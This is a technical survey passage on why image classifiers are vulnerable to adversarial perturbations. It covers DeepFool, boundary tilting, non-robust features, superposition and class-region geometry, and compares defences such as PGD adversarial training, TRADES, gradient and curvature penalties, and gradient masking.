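Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimate the robust radius by applying the linear formula over and over. For a two-class network with score f, the method starts at the input x and repeats three steps:

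1. Compute the score and its gradient ∇f at the current point.
2. Treat f as linear and move straight to the point where that linear function is zero. The step is −f ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂².
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The perturbation is the sum of the steps. The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the method then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to push the input across.

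The function f(x) = ‖x‖² − 4 has a circle of radius 2 as its boundary, and the point (4, 0) is 2 away from it. The score there is 12 and the gradient has length 8, so the first step has length 1.5. The next two steps have lengths 0.45 and 0.05, which brings the total to within 0.001 of the true distance. The method does worse from (1, 0), which is inside the circle and 1 away from the boundary. The score there is −3 and the gradient has length 2, so the first step again has length 1.5 and overshoots the boundary. The label has changed, so the method stops.

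With more than two classes, each round applies the linear formula to every rival class and steps towards the boundary that it estimates is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, so the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper limit on the robust radius. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes later attacks with the same aim, including FAB, which uses more elaborate projections and stays close to the boundary.

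The table gives the average perturbation as a share of the image's ℓ2 length. The last column gives 1/√d, the typical distance to a randomly oriented boundary.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 attack | Random boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
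| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | – | 0.26% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | – | 0.26% |

DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the 2013 attack and was at least 30 times as fast. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because that method used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them.

On MNIST, training put the boundary several times further from the images than a random boundary would be. On ImageNet, training put it only about as far away as a random one, although the networks classify most photographs correctly. The comparison is rough because the length of an image depends on how the software rescales it, and because any of the 999 other classes in ImageNet may happen to have a boundary nearby.

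### Why noise misses a nearby boundary

If the boundary is that close, why doesn't ordinary noise cross it? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how far an input must move when an attacker can use only some directions. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance R, and that the attacker may move only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. A vector of length 1 pointing straight at the boundary has a component of only about √(m/d) inside the subspace. The attacker must therefore travel about

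R √(d/m)

The distance is R, the worst case, when m = d. If the attacker has only a single random direction (m = 1), the distance is about R√d, which is nearly 400R for an ImageNet photograph.

Adding random noise to such a photograph will almost never push it across the boundary. Suppose the noise is 40 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, which has length R. The noise's component towards the boundary is then typically about a tenth of R, so crossing would take a component nearly ten standard deviations in size, which probably wouldn't occur in a billion billion trials. A network can therefore pass a test with plainly visible noise even when a perturbation too small to see would change its classification.

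If the attacker can choose any direction within a random subspace that has 1% of the dimensions, the required distance falls to 10R, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula for this distance, R√(d/m), on four networks by measuring the distance in random subspaces and dividing it by the value the formula gives. For the two ImageNet networks, the average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.04, even in subspaces with only 1% of the dimensions. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.10.

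The formula also holds for curved boundaries if they curve little over distances about the size of the perturbation, so its accuracy suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat near the data. In two-dimensional slices through three classifiers, the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except at corners where the boundaries of two classes meet. But the proof requires flatter boundaries as m shrinks, and the experiments went no lower than m = d/100, which is still about 1,500 dimensions for a photograph. The factor √d for a single random direction is therefore partly an extrapolation.

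In *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors (2018) found that boundaries near the data are flat along most directions and clearly curved along a few, and that the network is most vulnerable along those few. Different images also seem to share vulnerable directions. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) computed single, nearly invisible perturbations that each make a network misclassify natural images with high probability. This would be very unlikely if the boundaries near different images faced unrelated directions.

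### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation and propose that the boundary tilts until it lies almost alongside the data. In a two-dimensional example, one class is centred on (−1, 0) and the other on (1, 0). The first coordinate is fixed within each class, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.001. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has a weight vector of length 1 at an angle θ to the line joining the class centres.

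| Tilt θ | Weight vector | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | none |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | practically none |
| 89° | (0.017, 0.9998) | 0.017 | practically none |

At 89° the classifier misclassifies an example of the second class only if its second coordinate falls below −0.017, which is 17 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who can move that coordinate freely needs a change of just over 0.017. Test accuracy doesn't reflect this weakness, because the test examples hardly vary in that direction.

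*A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, an article that develops the argument, gives the formula for any number of dimensions. With equally many examples in each class, and with misclassified examples counted as negative, the average distance from the training data to a linear boundary is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where i and j are the average images of the two classes and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining them. In an example by Tanay and Griffin, the data follow a bell curve whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the thin direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the class averages differ only along the thick direction, it also cuts the average distance to about a sixth.

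A tilted boundary can therefore be accurate, but this doesn't explain why a learning algorithm would produce one. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They took their images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A support vector machine with regularisation left most of the noise images unfitted, and its boundary tilted by 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted every noise image by using accidental patterns, and its boundary tilted by 87°. A barely visible perturbation that looked like static could then make it misclassify an image.

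They saw the same with handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the regularisation, the tilt grew from 4° to 83°, while the error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. When regularisation was weaker than that, the weights moved into directions of low variance and the perturbations began to look like noise. When they first rescaled the data to give every principal direction equal variance, regularisation no longer protected the classifier. It misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could fool it.

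Tanay and Griffin present this as a hypothesis for deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* tests it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and the perturbations needed to fool the network became larger and visually more meaningful. But Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that weight decay seems to help less as models become more nonlinear. Either overfitting isn't the main cause in deep networks, or weight decay is the wrong way to prevent it there.

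Transfer is also hard to explain by overfitting. The 2013 experiments found some transfer between networks that shared no training images, but if boundaries tilt to fit particular noisy examples, the boundaries of networks trained on different examples should tilt in different directions.

### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain faint patterns that help predict the label, even on new images, so a network trained only for accuracy tends to learn them. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with an invisible change to the image, which can fool any network that has learned it.

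In their main experiment they trained a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
4. Label the perturbed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

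The new training set makes no sense to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless too, a network trained on it should do no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, each class always moved to the next one | 43.7% |

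The last row is the stricter test. With random classes, the perturbations may add a faint trace of cats' visible features to the images labelled "cat", which would help the new network a little. When every dog image is labelled "frog", the visible features point consistently to the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. Accuracy of 43.7% means the perturbations carried information that also exists in natural photographs.

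The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and did not help a new network classify ordinary images when used as training data. These examples exploit a fault in one network, so the title of the original paper is too sweeping. Eric Wallace argued that the new network in the original experiment partly copies the first. The training labels are the first network's predictions, and a model can learn a lot from another model's predictions even when they are wrong. This makes the 43.7% less surprising but doesn't refute the main point, because what the first network had learned was evidently useful on new images and was present in perturbations too small to see.

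### What gradient descent prefers

Training may also produce a fragile boundary when a robust one fits the data equally well. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and training examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

A simplified case shows what is at stake. Take m training examples x₁, …, x_m, each of length √d and all exactly perpendicular, with labels yᵢ = ±1. The linear classifier with the largest margin has the weight vector w = Σ yᵢxᵢ. Each example's score is d or −d, and w has length √(md), so each example lies at a distance of

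d / √(md) = √(d/m)

from the boundary. With d = 784 and m = 100, that is 2.8.

A ReLU network can be much more robust. It can have one hidden unit for each example xᵢ, which switches on only when x·xᵢ exceeds d/2 and then adds to the score for that example's label. A perturbation r changes x·xᵢ by at most √d‖r‖, so no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can switch any unit on or off. With d = 784, the robust radius is at least 14, five times that of the linear classifier.

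Vardi and colleagues show that once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) fits the data, it tends towards networks that achieve a given margin with small weights, rather than towards this robust network. The robust network needs separate weights for every example, whereas a direction that combines many examples achieves the same margin with smaller weights. The resulting network has adversarial perturbations of order √(d/m), like the linear classifier, and a single direction works for many examples, as with universal perturbations.

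Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to data in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. On such data, gradient flow reaches networks that classify new examples well but are easy to attack, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. The same bias toward small weights produces both the accuracy and the vulnerability.

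Natural photographs are far from perpendicular because most share large patches of similar brightness, and practical networks have many layers. The theorems prove that training can cause the problem without noisy labels or faint features, but not that it does so in image networks.

### Too few examples

A robust boundary may also take more data to find. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that, for certain Gaussian data, robust accuracy requires more examples than ordinary accuracy, and the number required grows at least as fast as √d.

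The effect is easy to reproduce with a linear classifier. Each input has 10,000 coordinates, which average 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with independent noise of standard deviation 5. The classifier's weight vector is the average of the training examples, with the signs of those from the second class reversed. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

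| Training examples | Typical score for the correct class | Typical variation in the score | Reduction by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 560 | 5,000 |

A classifier trained on one example labels nearly every new input correctly, because the errors in its 10,000 weights mostly cancel. The attacker aligns the perturbation with those errors so that they add up, and almost every attack succeeds. With 100 training examples, the weights are accurate enough that almost every attack fails.

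Salvatore and colleagues note, in discussing this theorem, that adding synthetic images from a generative model improves robust training in practice. But the theorem does not show how many photographs a network would need, because its Gaussian data are much simpler than photographs.

### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) investigate superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, as the cause of adversarial examples. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly changes the values the network computes for the others.

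If a layer with 1,000 dimensions represents 10,000 features in random directions, the overlap between two of them is typically about 0.025. An attacker who could change every feature by 0.01, raising or lowering each one as needed, would shift the reading of one chosen feature by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.025 = 2.5. This is the same calculation as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

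Gorton and Lewis report that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet-18, a moderate-sized image network, they tested only whether adversarial training changes superposition, and found that it does. But robust training could reduce superposition as a side effect, so this result doesn't establish that superposition affects robustness. Superposition also can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because logistic regression on 3s and 7s has no hidden features to overlap and is still easy to attack.

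### Oversized class regions

Salvatore and colleagues define a class's region as the set of all possible images, including those that resemble no photograph, to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the class's probability until that probability passes 90%, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

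They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. A second measure compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates.

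| Samples | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class regions of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The headline comparison of 3,060 dimensions with about 20 mixes the two measures, but the gap is large on either one. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's regions had participation ratios above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. The regions of CLIP, a network that matches images to text, were just as large for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

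In Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, a region that extends in nearly every direction must come close to every image. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions. If its centre and a point x are chosen at random in the unit cube, the expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second is the distance still left in the others.

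With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the formula gives a squared distance of 509 for d = 20, barely less than the 512 to another random point. For d = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50, while the formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so leaves out its short axes. Even 50 is far too large for an invisible attack, since the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per coordinate allows a squared ℓ2 length of at most 3.

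The test covered 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and those regions lay further from both random noise and real photographs. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional regions produced samples that people could recognise, such as a deer from a region with a participation ratio of 80. Samples from the other regions looked like noise.

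### Does the dimension cause the vulnerability?

The correlation across the 18 networks is clear, but part of it comes from the way the samples are made. Each sample starts as noise, and if a network is easy to fool, a tiny change raises its confidence above 90% while leaving the sample almost pure noise. A million unmodified noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, which is almost the same as the ordinary network's. So a region close to the starting noise produces a high estimate, whatever its shape further away.

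Strictly, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities are continuous, so any image with a probability above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above 90%. The estimates describe how the collected samples are spread.

The 90% threshold is also a problem because rescaling a network's scores can enlarge the confident region without moving the decision boundary or changing any robust radius. With two classes, multiplying the scores by ten turns a probability of 60% into 98%. Robust networks in the study typically gave correctly classified images a probability of only 60–70%, so the threshold is harder for them to reach than for ordinary networks, which often exceed 95%.

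Robustness also does not seem to require a low dimension. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The linear classifier for black and white half-images is robust too, and its regions vary in all 10,000 dimensions, since it ignores the left half and accepts many shades in the right half.

Faint predictive features could explain, at least in part, why robust networks have more compressed regions, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that they could not. A network that doesn't respond to faint patterns becomes confident only after large, coordinated changes to its input, and those changes make the samples less like noise. Training against attacks could therefore produce both the robustness and the lower estimate.

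### Observations that would separate the explanations

Tilting describes where the boundary lies, so it is compatible with any account of how training put it there. Gradient descent's bias towards small weights, a shortage of data and superposition could all contribute to the same tilted boundary. The explanations based on overfitting and on faint predictive features conflict more directly, because the vulnerable directions carry information about new images under the second but not the first. The relabelled data support the faint-feature explanation for many attacks on CIFAR-10, but Nakkiran's examples show that some attacks use patterns that are neither shared nor useful.

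Training on more clean data with the same method would help distinguish these accounts. If the boundary tilts because of overfitting or too few examples, robust radii should grow as the data increase. If the network uses faint features because they help it classify, the radii should stay small, since those features remain useful with more data. In the perpendicular setting of Vardi and colleagues, √(d/m) even shrinks as examples are added, although more examples from the same clusters need not have that effect.

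The informative experiment for superposition is to vary how many features share a layer in a full-sized image network, with the data and training method fixed, and measure whether the robust radii change too. Testing class regions takes less compute, because it only requires multiplying a trained network's scores by a positive constant and sampling its regions again. This scaling changes no labels, so if the estimated dimension changes, it can change without affecting robustness.

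## Training methods that flatten the function or move the boundary

A training method can make a classifier harder to attack by lowering the slope of its score near the data, lowering the curvature, or moving the decision boundary further from the data. Most methods do more than one of these, and measuring the slope alone doesn't show whether the boundary has moved.

### Multi-step adversarial training

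Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. Choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum is the loss after the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had approximated it with one fast gradient sign step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), starting from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they took seven steps of size 2/255 for every training image.

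With two classes and labels y = ±1, the loss falls as yf(x) rises, so the worst perturbation r within the budget minimizes yf(x + r). This minimum is positive exactly when the classifier is correct for every perturbation within the budget, so the min-max problem acts directly on the position of the boundary. Training can raise the minimum by increasing the margin at x or by reducing how far the score falls nearby, but the problem does not restrict the slope beyond the budget.

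A network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, so an attack may miss the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the PGD attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks they reached lay far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher peaks, so a network trained to resist PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks. Isolated higher peaks could still exist.

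Each weight update uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with a few steps, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
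| One fast gradient sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same design reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3, adversarial training gave 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robust training needs larger networks. Small MNIST networks that learned the digits well with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. The worst-case loss fell as the researchers repeatedly doubled the network's size. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate the data points, but separating the small cubes of permitted perturbations around those points requires a more complicated one.

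### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. An attack succeeds on an example either because the classifier was already wrong or because it was right but the boundary lies within ε. Hence

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under the 20-step attack. The boundary error is therefore about 41.5%, or more if a stronger attack exists. Most failures under attack are images that the network classifies correctly when they are unperturbed but that lie too close to the boundary.

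Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

J(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max J(f(x), f(x + r))

The first term compares the output with the label, and the second compares the output at x with the output at the worst nearby point. The second term doesn't use the label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images. Raising 1/λ gives the second term more weight.

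Zhang and colleagues describe the second term as making the output smooth and so pushing the boundary away, but these are different effects. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, note that the published code measures the difference between the two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), where p and q are the class probabilities at the two points. They also show that, for small perturbations, the penalty depends on the squared slope of the outputs. With two classes the approximation is

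½ p(1 − p) × (change in score)²

where p is the probability of the positive class at x. The table compares this approximation with the exact penalty.

| Score at x | Lowest score within the budget | Exact penalty | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 30 | −10 | 10.0 | almost 0 |

Multiplying the score by ten makes it ten times as steep. This almost removes the penalty if the boundary is outside the budget, because both probabilities are close to 1, but increases it almost tenfold if the boundary is inside. The exact penalty therefore depends mainly on where the boundary is. The approximation does not capture this because it depends on the slope at x, where the probabilities have stopped changing.

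On CIFAR-10, putting more weight on the second term raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean images.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, the figures were 84.9% and 56.6%. On MNIST, accuracy on clean digits fell by only a quarter of a percentage point across the weights in the table.

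TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. The organisers ran the five best attacks from another track against each network and scored it by the average ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. This score directly estimates distance to the boundary, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.4%.

Zhang and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict by constructing a problem in which the true label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors without an attack, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The classes touch in this problem, but Yang and colleagues found gaps between image classes several times wider than the usual perturbation budgets, so the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10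 must have another cause.

### Gradient penalties

A cheaper approach replaces the search for the worst perturbation with the first-order (linear) formula behind the fast gradient sign method. Under an ℓ∞ budget, that formula puts the largest rise in the loss at ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The min-max problem then becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient:

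minimise the average of J(x) + ε‖g‖₁

Helland and VanHoudnos show that a gradient penalty is the first-order approximation to adversarial training for perturbations bounded in any ℓp norm. In practice, researchers multiply the penalty by an adjustable weight.

For two classes, ‖g‖ equals (1 − p) times the slope of the score at x, where p is the probability of the correct class. With a slope of 10, raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces ‖g‖ from 1 to 0.01. If the score is linear, the larger margin at p = 0.999 also puts the boundary farther from x. A nonlinear score may fall sharply a short distance from x, and the penalty does not reflect that drop.

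Measured results for gradient penalties vary widely. Zhang and colleagues used one version to train a CIFAR-10 model that had 95.3% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD with a budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues used another version and got 80.7% on clean images and 21.3% under attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that gradient penalties protected about as well as training on many-step attacks, but they tested perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 0.031. The first-order formula becomes less accurate as the budget grows, which would explain at least part of the difference.

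Johnson and Rim reduce the computation further by penalising the network's response along only a few directions. They calculate these from the weights and hidden-layer values, without taking a gradient with respect to the input. On MNIST, removing those directions from adversarial perturbations reduced the success rate of attacks from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.4%. Training took 8.7 times less computation than with 40-step PGD. The networks were as robust as those trained with 40-step PGD to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the input's norm, but less robust to larger ones.

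### Curvature penalties

Curvature determines how wrong the first-order formula can be. Let γ be the largest difference between J(x + r) and J(x) + r·g within the budget. Then

J(x + r) ≤ J(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ

Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.10 on an image, with ε‖g‖₁ = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Under any permitted perturbation, the loss is then at most 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45. A wrong label requires a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so no permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify the image.

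A curvature penalty reduces γ by discouraging the gradient from changing near x, for example by comparing gradients at two neighbouring points. A local linearity penalty searches for the point where the first-order formula has the largest error and penalises that error. Like full adversarial training, this search takes gradient steps, but it can use fewer of them.

Reducing γ alone doesn't ensure robustness, because a function can have no curvature and still be very steep, as 100x is. A curvature penalty makes the gradient at x a more reliable predictor of how the function changes nearby, but the network is robust only if that gradient is also small compared with the margin. Training uses only an estimate of γ, so the inequality above doesn't guarantee robustness.

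### Slope, robustness and overfitting compared

Yang and colleagues trained networks with several of these methods and measured their slope and accuracy. To measure slope, they searched within the budget around each test image for the point that gave the largest change in output per unit of input change, then averaged these ratios over the images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 0.031 and a ten-step attack. The last column is training accuracy under attack minus test accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

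| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average slope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 42.7 |

Yang and colleagues stress that more robust methods generally produce smaller slopes. However, the gradient penalty produced almost the same slope as adversarial training but half the accuracy under attack. The local linearity penalty produced a slope three times as large as the gradient penalty's, with about the same accuracy under attack.

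The mismatch is even clearer on Restricted ImageNet, where the budget was 0.005. TRADES with 1/λ = 1 produced an average slope of 2,145 and an accuracy under attack of 79.9%. The gradient penalty produced an average slope of 887 and an accuracy under attack of 62.1%. The steeper network was much harder to fool, and its margins may have been large enough to offset its slope. The averages could also obscure much steeper slopes at a few images, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

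The adversarially trained network also generalized poorly under attack (last column). It classified about 93% of its training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the test images. It had learned a boundary that stays away from the training images, but new images often fall close to that boundary or on the wrong side of it.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. For TRADES with 1/λ = 6, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3% and the slope fell from 13.1 to 8.1. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the slope rose from 26.2 to 31.6 in their results, although they say that dropout lowers it for all the methods, and accuracy under attack barely changed. On SVHN, dropout improved both measures for adversarial training and for TRADES.

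Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since the first multi-step results, from 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017 to 56.4% for TRADES in 2019, under a 1,000-step attack. The strongest networks in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 comparison exceeded 70%. An attacker can still fool these networks on more than a fifth of the images with perturbations that people barely notice.

### False smoothness

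A network can be flat at the data points and steep just beyond them. Its gradient at a data point x is then small or points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, so a weak attack fails even though the decision boundary is close. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients.

For example, take the score

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 0.1x₁ − 100 max(0, x₂ − 0.05)

at the input (0, 0), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The gradient there is (0.1, 0), so the slope looks harmless. The fast gradient sign method lowers x₁ by 0.1 and leaves x₂ alone, which reduces the score from 1 to 0.99. More steps from the same starting point do no better. But raising x₂ by 0.06 brings the score to zero.

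A random start helps the attacker. If the attacker first moves x₂ to a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, it has a one in four chance of landing above 0.05, where the gradient reveals the steep direction. With twenty random starts, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding the attack. In a real network with thousands of coordinates, the steep region may be much harder to hit.

Training on a one-step attack can produce this kind of function. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the fast gradient sign method with a large perturbation budget resisted the narrow set of examples that attack produced but had no resistance to PGD. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same examples as PGD, so one-step training was a reasonable substitute for PGD training.

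Many published defences turned out to rely on masked gradients. Zhang and colleagues list five for CIFAR-10 whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under attacks designed to get around the masking. Defensive distillation, an older case, smooths a network's output by training it on the softened probabilities of another network, but it gives almost no protection against strong attacks.

The choice of attack matters even for a network whose gradients aren't masked. Zhang and colleagues' larger TRADES network had 84.9% accuracy on clean images, 81.2% under one well-known attack, 61.4% under DeepFool and 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps. Testing it with only the first attack would have made it look almost completely robust. PGD with 20 steps gave 56.6%, so the extra steps made little difference, although a different kind of attack might lower accuracy further.

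### What attack trajectories measure

Some researchers look for signs of robustness in the path an attack takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on a small convolutional network trained in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale pictures of clothing.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.2 |
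|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending only 0.05 apart. These loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so we would expect similar curves. Durgule concludes that the shape of the loss curve doesn't indicate how robust a network is, but bases this on comparing the curves with the networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2, which are 60 points apart.

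The gradient directions are better evidence for the conclusion. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained with ε = 0.2. By this measure the first network had a much smoother loss, yet it was slightly less robust at ε = 0.1 and far less robust at ε = 0.2. Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks most clearly, as expected, since a changed label means the attack has crossed the boundary.

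The table also shows that adversarial training moves the boundary only about as far as the training requires. After training at ε = 0.1, most images are between 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST when perturbations were slightly larger than those used in training.

### Boundary direction and recognisable perturbations

Adversarial training also seems to rotate the boundary. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that it removes the tilt described by Tanay and Griffin, in which the boundary leans towards directions where the data hardly vary. They trained small networks on two elongated clusters of points in a plane. The ordinary network's boundary was tilted. Training on weak attacks reduced the tilt, and training on strong attacks reduced it more.

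In image networks, they could test only a consequence of the conjecture. If the boundary isn't tilted, the shortest path across it should lead towards images of the other class rather than static. They used a generative network to estimate how far an image lies from the set of natural-looking images. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to that set, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

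Helland and VanHoudnos asked what makes such perturbations recognisable to people. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several methods, then started from random noise and took 2,048 gradient steps towards a chosen class, with no limit on the size of the change.

| Training | What the resulting images looked like |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Noise, with a few classes identifiable in hindsight |
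| Defensive distillation | Patterns, rarely enough to identify the class |
| Gradient penalty | Recognisable parts, such as tyres or antlers |
| Adversarial training, one-step or PGD | Often a recognisable animal or vehicle |
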